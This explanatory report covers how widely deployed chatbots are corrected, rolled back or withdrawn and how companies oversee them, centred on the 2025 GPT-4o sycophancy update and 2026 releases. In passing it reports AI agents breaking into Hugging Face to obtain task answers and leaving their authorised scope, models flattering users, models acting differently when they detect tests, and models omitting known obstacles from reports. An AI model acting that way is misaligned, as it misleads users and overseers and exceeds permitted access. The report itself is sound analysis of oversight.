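# How widely deployed AI chatbots are corrected or withdrawn, and who oversees them

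## What a deployed chatbot consists of and what withdrawing it can mean

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language using a large language model, a mathematical model of text that computes a reply one fragment at a time. Companies offer chatbots as websites and phone apps and build them into search engines, shops and office software. The most widely used is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported "more than" that number in December.

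When a widely deployed chatbot gives bad answers in public, the company behind it can switch it off, or change one of its components and leave the rest running. Some components take minutes to change, while others take weeks.

### The layers

The bottom layer of a deployed chatbot is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a message into a reply. The developer, the company that trains the model and usually hosts it, sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this process as lasting months. Engineers can't reliably find the source of an unwanted behavior in the weights and delete it the way they might delete a faulty line of code.

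After this first training, a model continues text and makes a poor assistant. Post-training, a later stage that uses example answers and reward signals, shapes its behaviour, including what it refuses, how long its answers are and how readily it agrees with the user. To correct behaviour at this stage, the developer has to prepare new examples or rewards, train the model again and test the result, which usually takes days or weeks. The correction may also be incomplete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, favours the kind of answer that people rated highly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it steers a model away from dangerous output without removing the ability to produce it.

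The one fast way to change the weights is a rollback, which replaces the live version with an earlier one. A rollback needs no training, only a stored copy and time to load it onto the servers, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

Developers can change most of what surrounds the weights more quickly than the weights themselves. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in plain text, that the model receives before the user's message. It covers such things as the model's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. An engineer can edit it and have the new wording in use within minutes, but a mistake reaches users just as fast.

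Many chatbots also call on search engines, image generators and other tools, which a developer can turn off separately, for example removing image generation while leaving conversation available. These are large services in themselves. Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT generates 1.5 billion images a week and handles about a fifth as many search queries as Google, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Some tools now also act on a user's behalf. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's always-on agents, called "dots", can sign in to a user's accounts on websites and pay for purchases once the user confirms.

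Classifiers are smaller automated systems that flag or block users' requests or the chatbot's answers. Tightening an existing classifier takes minutes. Building one for a new kind of fault takes longer because it must be trained on examples of that fault, though it needs far less training than the main model.

The outermost layer consists of the app or website and the API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send messages to the model. At this layer, the developer controls who can use the chatbot, how often, and which model answers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model for everyone on its Free and Go plans within the week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. This changed the model but not the app's name or users' accounts.

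Readers therefore learn little from a headline about a company "pulling" its chatbot. The company may have switched off a feature, rolled back to an earlier version, suspended the model (taken it offline but left open the possibility of return), or retired it (permanently ended access to it, as planned). None of these actions deletes the model's weights, and a suspended model can return within hours.

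### Who holds the weights, and who runs the chatbot

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model, so every message passes through machines it controls. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a better version later but cannot make anyone install it, and whoever runs a copy can remove the system prompt and the classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models from their scheme, citing Llama 2 and BLOOM as examples, and call restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable".

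In a common arrangement that falls between a hosted chatbot and a published model, a business partner also holds the weights or runs the model on its own servers. A complete shutdown then has to cover every host. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, as an example of a company whose infrastructure any monitoring has to cover. They advise developers to record who has full access to a model and where it runs.

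The organisation whose name is on a chatbot may be a deployer, meaning that it offers the public a chatbot built on someone else's model, as an airline or a city government might. A deployer typically writes its own system prompt, chooses the documents the chatbot searches, and can take its own service down immediately, but it cannot repair the model. The developer can cut the deployer off, but it may know little about the deployer's customers, and any change it makes to the model affects every deployer at once. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to include the right to make corrections, along with fallback options, such as an older model or human staff, for customers for whom an interruption could cause serious harm.

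### Five kinds of correction

A deployment correction is any action that restricts or changes a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues sort these corrections into five kinds. The right-hand column below adds the layer where each kind mainly takes effect.

| Kind of correction | Measures that O'Brien and colleagues list | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking individuals or groups; keeping access only for an approved list | App and API |
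| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users or of applications | App and API |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filtering of answers; shorter memory within a conversation; session resets; less autonomy; removal of a dangerous ability | Classifiers and settings; for removal of an ability, the weights |
| Limits on uses | Bans on high-stakes applications; a narrower model for one purpose; limits on browsing and other tools | Usage policy, tools, sometimes the weights |
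| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destruction of the model; a ban on relaunch until an independent review approves it | Hosting |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, political operatives use AI agents to destabilise a small country shortly after the developer has raised the number of prompts it allows per hour. The developer restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. It spends several months identifying the culprits, then lifts the cap again without having retrained any model.

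Shutdown is the most drastic of the five options, but it is quite practical for a product that few others depend on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues cite both but worry that they are poor guides to the future, since neither had been around long enough for other businesses to build on it. A model that thousands of applications rely on is harder to withdraw. Removal can break those applications and send their owners to a competitor, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. A developer therefore has both legitimate and self-serving reasons to hesitate.

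The paper's procedure for using these tools has four phases, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to computer security incidents. In preparation, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets thresholds for responding, and records who may make which decisions. During monitoring, it gathers data on the running model, retests it periodically, and separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution begins once staff confirm a serious incident. They first contain it, for instance by disabling an account, and then correct the cause, which may require changing the model and testing that the fix has broken nothing else. In the follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore service, informs customers, and examines why its earlier checks missed the problem.

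O'Brien and colleagues were writing about catastrophes, meaning several million deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order. Most public cases are ordinary product failures, in which a chatbot insults people, flatters them, or makes things up. The proposed tools suit these failures well enough, including those of Tay and Galactica. The thresholds for using them fit less well, because even one answer containing a workable pathogen design may be unacceptable, whereas the damage from a chatbot that flatters its users grows with the number of people it reaches. The paper is also a proposal, not a record of what companies do. O'Brien and colleagues expected leading developers to have some of the tools already but doubted that these would be enough. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still listed deployment corrections among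 the unsolved problems of their field.

### Time to correction

For an ordinary failure, then, speed matters a good deal. The time to correction is the time to notice a fault, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time for the fix to reach users. A rough sum gives the number of people affected in the meantime:

people exposed = fault rate × traffic × time to correction

Suppose two million people an hour each ask a chatbot a question, and after an update one answer in 2,000 contains harmful medical advice, so 1,000 people an hour receive it. If the developer takes ten hours to notice the problem, six to decide what to do and two to put a new system prompt in place, correction takes 18 hours and 18,000 people receive the bad advice. If the repair needs two weeks of post-training instead of a new prompt, correction takes 352 hours and the number rises to 352,000. Adding a classifier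 at hour 18 that catches nine in ten bad answers while the training continues would reduce that total to about 51,000.

The sum is crude because it treats every visitor as a new person, although some return and meet the fault repeatedly, and it counts a mild error the same as a lethal one. But it does show which factor each correction reduces. Blocking users, capping their messages or shutting the model down reduces traffic, while filters and feature limits reduce the fault rate, and both can happen long before anyone has found the cause. A cautious rollout, which releases an update to a growing share of users, keeps traffic to the update low in the hours before anyone notices a fault.

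Detecting a fault can take longer than deciding what to do about it, even with an automatic alarm. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at one in the morning. About 15 per cent of answers are affected in the first hour, rising to about 30 per cent over the next. An automatic limit cuts off nearly all customers once 3 per cent of answers count as unsatisfactory. But only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can mark it as bad, since the rest go straight into other software. If the limit is based on all answers, complaints can therefore reach at most 1.5 per cent in the first hour, and the limit can't be triggered until the share of bad answers has doubled. The decision is quicker. The chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the night shift consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

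### Three forms of human oversight

Companies and laws often promise "human oversight" of AI, but the phrase can refer to different kinds of work. People may review individual answers, monitor a running system, or decide whether to release a model to the public, keep it available or withdraw it.

Human reviewers cannot check every answer from a chatbot with a mass public, although this is probably the form of oversight most people imagine. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each message and its answer would get through 960 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need some 2.6 million reviewers working every day. The service then had just over 700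 million weekly users. If today's 1.2 billion write as often as people did then, they send more than four billion messages a day, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) indicates that people use the service more often over time. Checking each answer before delivery would also make replies too slow for a conversation, and few users would want a stranger to read everything they type.

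Reviewers can find fairly common faults by reading a random sample of answers. If one answer in 2,000 is faulty, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five faulty ones, and eleven people can read the whole sample in a day, though they may not recognise the faults. A fault that appears once in ten million answers will almost never turn up in such a sample, yet at 2.5 billion messages a day it would occur 250 times. To find faults that rare, developers depend on classifiers, complaints and outsiders who look for them.

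Monitoring a running system means watching those signals and investigating the ones that look serious. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving this job to a security operations centre, the kind of round-the-clock team that large companies already use to defend against hackers. The staff see only what the automated systems pass on to them, so they have nothing to investigate if the alarms are too lax. If the alarms are too sensitive, the staff learn to treat every alert as false.

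Decisions about release and shutdown are few enough for a handful of people to make carefully, so this is the one form of oversight that does not get harder as traffic grows. It depends on what those people know and whether they are free to say no. O'Brien and colleagues decline to recommend how a company should divide the authority, but they mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker may pull to stop the production line.

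## Review before launch and the faulty GPT-4o update that passed it

OpenAI faced such a release decision in April 2025, about an update to GPT-4o. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some staff who had talked with it felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released it on 24 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains how the company reviewed updates and how this one got through. OpenAI is describing its own mistake, but it is fairly frank about who had doubts and why it overruled them.

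### The stages of review

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Its engineers often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one candidate model, and then checked it before launch.

Part of the check was offline evaluation, in which the candidate model answered stored sets of questions with no users involved. The sets covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow a direct comparison between an old version and a new one, but they only detect faults that someone has thought to write questions for.

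Spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", partly make up for this. Experienced model designers talk with the candidate at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models ought to behave, but they also rely on taste.

Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack, but also covered answers to people in high-stakes situations, such as those asking about suicide or health. For models that might be among the most capable in existence, OpenAI added a check for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance by creating biological weapons. It reserved red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave, for those models and for risky new kinds of product. A new personality for a year-old model would not obviously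 qualify for red teaming.

Candidates that reached this stage went into an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred when they saw both, and how much they used the service.

Of these stages, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. Even among these, it used its measurements of hallucination (the invention of facts) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Results from the other stages served as evidence for the people who made the decision. The tests that could stop a launch did not cover sycophancy, because a person who asks for an opinion on a business plan has no bad intentions, and excessive praise for the plan breaks no rule about weapons or hacking.

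### How the update became sycophantic

The fault arose in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI weights and combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and users' approval. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next.

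Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, one for quality and one for users' approval, and a weight w between 0 and 1 sets how much approval counts:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

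Suppose a training reward is a weighted average of quality and approval, with weight w on approval. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. At w = 0.2, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.58. At w = 0.5, the flattering one does, 0.70 to 0.65. The order switches at about w = 0.43. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.15, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and real training shifts probabilities instead of picking a single winner. But the example shows why testing each change separately gave poor evidence about their combined effect.

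It is less clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In a 2025 post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using these ratings in training for the first time after collecting them for years. But the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had mentioned such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches models, and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI later said that memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

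### The decision to launch

In review, the candidate's offline evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, was not yet part of that process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

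OpenAI then launched the update because it had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, despite a few testers' unease. The company has since called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest error of the whole affair.

The importance of the testers' concerns is easier to see afterwards. Almost any change of tone will feel off to someone who knows the old version well, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But instead of either launching or stopping the update, OpenAI could have held it for a few days, asked the testers for examples, and turned those examples into a test. Nothing in its account suggests that the update was urgent, and it expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce it.

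The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. Meanwhile, people shared screenshots in which ChatGPT praised whatever they wrote, and one person on Reddit said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

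By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The fault was live for three to four days before OpenAI made any correction, and for about five before the old version was back everywhere. OpenAI took most of that time to notice the fault. The new instructions reached users within hours of the decision, and a rollback that took ten minutes instead of a day would have shortened the episode by a fifth at most. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update probably reached well over a hundred million people.

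### What a small trial can miss

A trial with a small share of users has the same weakness as a random sample of answers, since rare faults may never turn up in it. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and a trial covers n independent conversations. The chance that the trial contains no instance of the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set this chance to 5 per cent:

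(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

If a trial of n conversations produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or up to 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't establish that. To lower the bound to 1,000 failures in a billion, the developer would need three million conversations without a failure.

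Real trials are weaker than the formula suggests. If the 30,000 conversations come from 3,000 people with ten each, and the fault only affects people in a certain state of mind, the trial has sampled only 3,000 cases. Up to 1 person in 1,000 could be vulnerable without any of them appearing in the trial, which is half a million people among 500 million users. The formula also assumes that someone recognises every failure, but a user may well give a thumbs-up to a confident but false answer about a drug.

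The GPT-4o update passed review for a different reason. Its sycophancy was common enough for testers to sense it before launch and for the public to notice it within days, so even a modest trial must have contained many examples. OpenAI missed them in the trial because it was measuring what users liked, which includes flattery.

With a measure like that, a larger trial only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose users compare answers from the old and new versions, and choose the new version's more flattering answer 52 per cent of the time. In 30,000 comparisons, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 0.3 percentage points, so the new version's result is about seven standard errors above an even split. With three million comparisons, it would be nearly seventy standard errors above.

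A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 offers experimental evidence for that preference. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the study examined 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they sided with the user on personal dilemmas 49 per cent more often than a human did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A short trial would record users' satisfaction but miss later consequences, such as a quarrel with a friend.

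A developer can test for sycophancy without asking anyone what they like. For instance, it could put each question to a model twice, once from a user who favours a plan and once from a user who opposes it, and count how often the verdict changes to match the user's view. If that happened in 20 per cent of cases with the old version and 40 per cent with the new one, 400 pairs of questions for each would be enough to show that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. This takes very little effort compared with an A/B test, but someone has to suspect the fault first, and the testers' remarks gave OpenAI its best chance to do so.

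### Releasing in steps

Since no test before launch catches everything, a developer can also release an update gradually, perhaps to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then all, studying the results at each step before continuing. The A/B test is in effect the first of these steps.

In a staged rollout, the pauses matter more than the number of steps. Suppose a service has 100 million users a day and staff need three days to recognise a fault. If the rollout spreads evenly over the first day, half the users on average have the new version that day and all of them have it on the next two, which makes 250 million person-days of exposure. Holding the release at 1 per cent for those three days would reduce that to three million. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout within about a day and then watched for two, so all users already had the update by the time the company understood the problem.

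Limiting an update to a small share of users at first has drawbacks. The developer must run two versions side by side, and some users wait longer for improvements, which is not worthwhile when the update fixes a security hole. A fault may also take longer to notice when fewer people encounter it, especially if the developer relies on screenshots on social media to learn of it. But 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users in 2025 was still five million people a week, enough for any statistical test. Deciding what staff should monitor during the pause is harder. If OpenAI had held its update at 1 per cent for a week and watched only the ratings, it would have just repeated the A/B test with more people.

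By 2026 OpenAI was spreading some releases over weeks. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced the GPT-5.6 family in June, starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and planned general availability for the following weeks. ChatGPT's default model changed on 6 August, but the versions added that day were new. OpenAI's August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them from the July versions only by month of release. The earlier stages had therefore tested models closely related to the one that ordinary users received.

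Updates to the default model can still spread fast. Subscribers began to receive GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, and free accounts worldwide began to receive a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, a day later. *Бесплатный ChatGPT прокачали* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that Luna would not appear in every account at once. Releasing a model by subscription plan is a weaker safeguard than releasing it to a random 1 per cent of users, because paying users differ from free ones and in this case were using a different model.

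Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paid users could keep the previous model for three months. This lets subscribers put off an unwelcome update. It also keeps the old version running on OpenAI's servers, which should make a rollback easier.

### The promised reforms and review in 2026

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality formally as possible reasons to block a launch. These concerns could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was someone's judgement. OpenAI also promised to give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. Some updates would go first to volunteers for feedback, in what it called an "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle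 updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about judgement is the most significant, because keeping it would have changed the outcome in April. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since a blocked launch leaves little public evidence. The alpha phase is less convincing because volunteer testers are probably enthusiasts, and nobody knows whether they would complain about flattery sooner than the users in the A/B test did.

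Outsiders can follow OpenAI's testing through what it publishes. The company issues system cards, which are technical reports on the testing of a model, and now adds addenda for updates that would once have had a line in the release notes. At first these could come late. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It published the evaluations in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, over three weeks after the update went live. In 2026, it published the cards for new default models on the day of release.

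The cards also cover much more than misuse. The card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on health, simulated conversations with people in mental distress, hallucination and deceptive behaviour towards users. One section reports how the models perform in cases that users had flagged, which is a sounder use of complaints than turning them directly into a reward. But publishing a score does not commit OpenAI to stopping a launch if the score is poor. Most of the firm thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's first point in the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it came out in September 2026, was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

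The tests can be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A more awkward problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the same result from GPT-4o would have been.

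One possible answer is to make tests more like ordinary use. In 2026 OpenAI presented Deployment Simulation, a method that tries to predict before release how a model will behave in use. Gentic.news, a site whose articles are partly machine-written, notes that the method's reported 92 per cent success rate is for predicting the direction of a change, not the size of the error rate. Knowing the direction could still help, since in April 2025 OpenAI had no reliable warning that its new version would flatter people more than the old one.

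OpenAI does not publish the most detailed system cards. In *GPT-5.6*, written while the model was still in preview, Mowshowitz called its card a light read and said that cards from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, contained a lot that it lacked. Longer cards give outsiders more to examine, but they don't show how much a tester's concerns affect the company's decisions.

### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

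In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions that an AI agent has permission to use. For example, an agent assigned to repair one program leaves its scope if it breaks into a neighbouring server to finish the job, even if the repair is good. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

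OpenAI's agents had recently shown such behaviour when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a task they were working on. In late September the company paused training its most capable models for the second time in three months, and it resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models, as The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, which gives reviewers measurements to use instead of impressions. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, overstepped its limits in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, compared with about 5 per cent for its predecessor.

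OpenAI missed a launch date by shelving the model, but it didn't take anything away from users. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer version, is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. Testing had also shown that users could more easily persuade the models to ignore their restrictions, and OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse.

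OpenAI released the models with other faults that it knew about. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Most of the reactions that Mowshowitz, a blogger, collected were negative, but his collection was not a survey.

The other decision concerned a much weaker model with far more users. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, which serves people who use ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans or without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their GPT-6 messages. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI said in its release notes that the update was meant to make answers more concise and reduce "overly flattering language". Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's sycophancy two weeks earlier, but there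 is no evidence that the lawsuit prompted the update.

In the addendum that OpenAI published the same day, it reported that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six measures it had used. The rates remained lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model of August. OpenAI showed them only in a chart, without figures in the text, but it did give figures for its health tests, which Infobae reproduces:

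| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Most of these declines are small, but they are all in the same direction. The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97 points. If the old score was about as uncertain, the three-point drop is a little over twice what chance would typically produce, so it is probably real. Even small declines affect many answers at this scale. If an update raises the share of answers with a factual error by a tenth of a percentage point, a million more answers in every billion will contain one.

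Whether the release broke OpenAI's promise of May 2025 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI had promised to consider hallucination as a reason to block a launch, which doesn't commit it to blocking every update that scores worse than the last. The August model had been a clear improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, it produced answers with a factual error about 62 per cent less often. After the new release, free users were still better off than with the August model, but worse off than with the version they had been using for the previous three weeks. A developer that can choose which model to compare against will usually find one that permits the launch.

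There is still a reasonable case for the trade. Flattery can also do harm, as in the report of the user who stopped taking a medicine, and a somewhat less accurate model that contradicts people may serve them better than a more accurate one that defers to them. Whether the trade was a good one depends on how much flattery the update removed. The specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, observed that OpenAI's note on the update included no sample conversations or comparative results on that point.

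## How faults are noticed after launch

After a model is launched, millions of people ask it things its developer didn't think of, which gives the developer far more evidence about the model than any test could. Staff can read only a tiny part of that evidence. The developer learns of a fault from automated classifiers, samples of conversations, users' ratings and complaints, or outsiders such as researchers and journalists.

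### Where reports of faults come from

Only automated systems can check all the traffic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of automated checks. Fast classifiers screen messages and answers as they pass, slower ones that need more computing power re-examine what the fast ones flag, and other programs go through stored conversations in batches. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. That rate would be hard to reach without automation.

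Classifiers, like the tests before launch, detect only what someone has thought to look for. Automatic monitors miss even some ordinary technical faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Software probably does worse at recognising bad advice, which doesn't show up as an error or a slow reply the way many cloud faults do.

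A person reading a random sample of a chatbot's answers can recognise a fault that nobody has defined, but the sample will usually miss rare faults. Reviewers also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 answers given in serious mental-health situations agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Reviewers without that training, working through a queue, are unlikely to be more consistent.

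Users know what they wanted from an answer, and collecting their ratings costs the developer almost nothing. But users can only report faults they recognise. Someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may well be grateful for the answer, so the people harmed most may be the least likely to complain.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Eight offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, mostly security ones. Only four clearly described a way for employees to raise concerns. The companies may do more than they publish.

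Outside researchers can put the same questions to several chatbots and compare the answers, but they rarely see real users' conversations. Journalists can spend weeks on one case and talk to the family involved. Social media is the fastest of these channels when an answer is so funny or shocking that one screenshot shows the problem. It is less useful for errors such as a wrong dose of a medicine, which looks much like a right one in a screenshot.

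### From an alert to a decision

According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, when an automated system flags a conversation for possible violence, a trained reviewer reads it in context, considering any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation that warrants a ban, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban.

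Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature introduced in May 2026, lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. A person reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for that review. OpenAI tells the contact the general reason for the alert but doesn't share the conversation. Before the review, it tells the user that an alert is possible, so a false alarm can upset the user even if no alert goes out.

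These procedures deal with the user. If reviewers keep seeing the same bad answer, that information has to reach engineers who can change the system prompt or retrain the model. OpenAI describes this step only in general terms.

A company's leaders can also know about a flag and do too little in response. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some recommended contacting the police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company banned the account, but the user opened another. The shooting, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people and injured 27.

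OpenAI explained that the conversations had not indicated an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It also argued that too many referrals would do harm, since an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Altman apologised to the town in April (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia sued the company in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI now describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

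Employees saw the first account's conversations but disagreed about what they meant, so detection did not fail, at least for that account. Deciding whether to call the police was harder at the time than it looks afterwards, because most people who write to a chatbot about violence never hurt anyone, and reviewers have to pick out the few who will.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, which sounds accurate. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

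| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94 per cent. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

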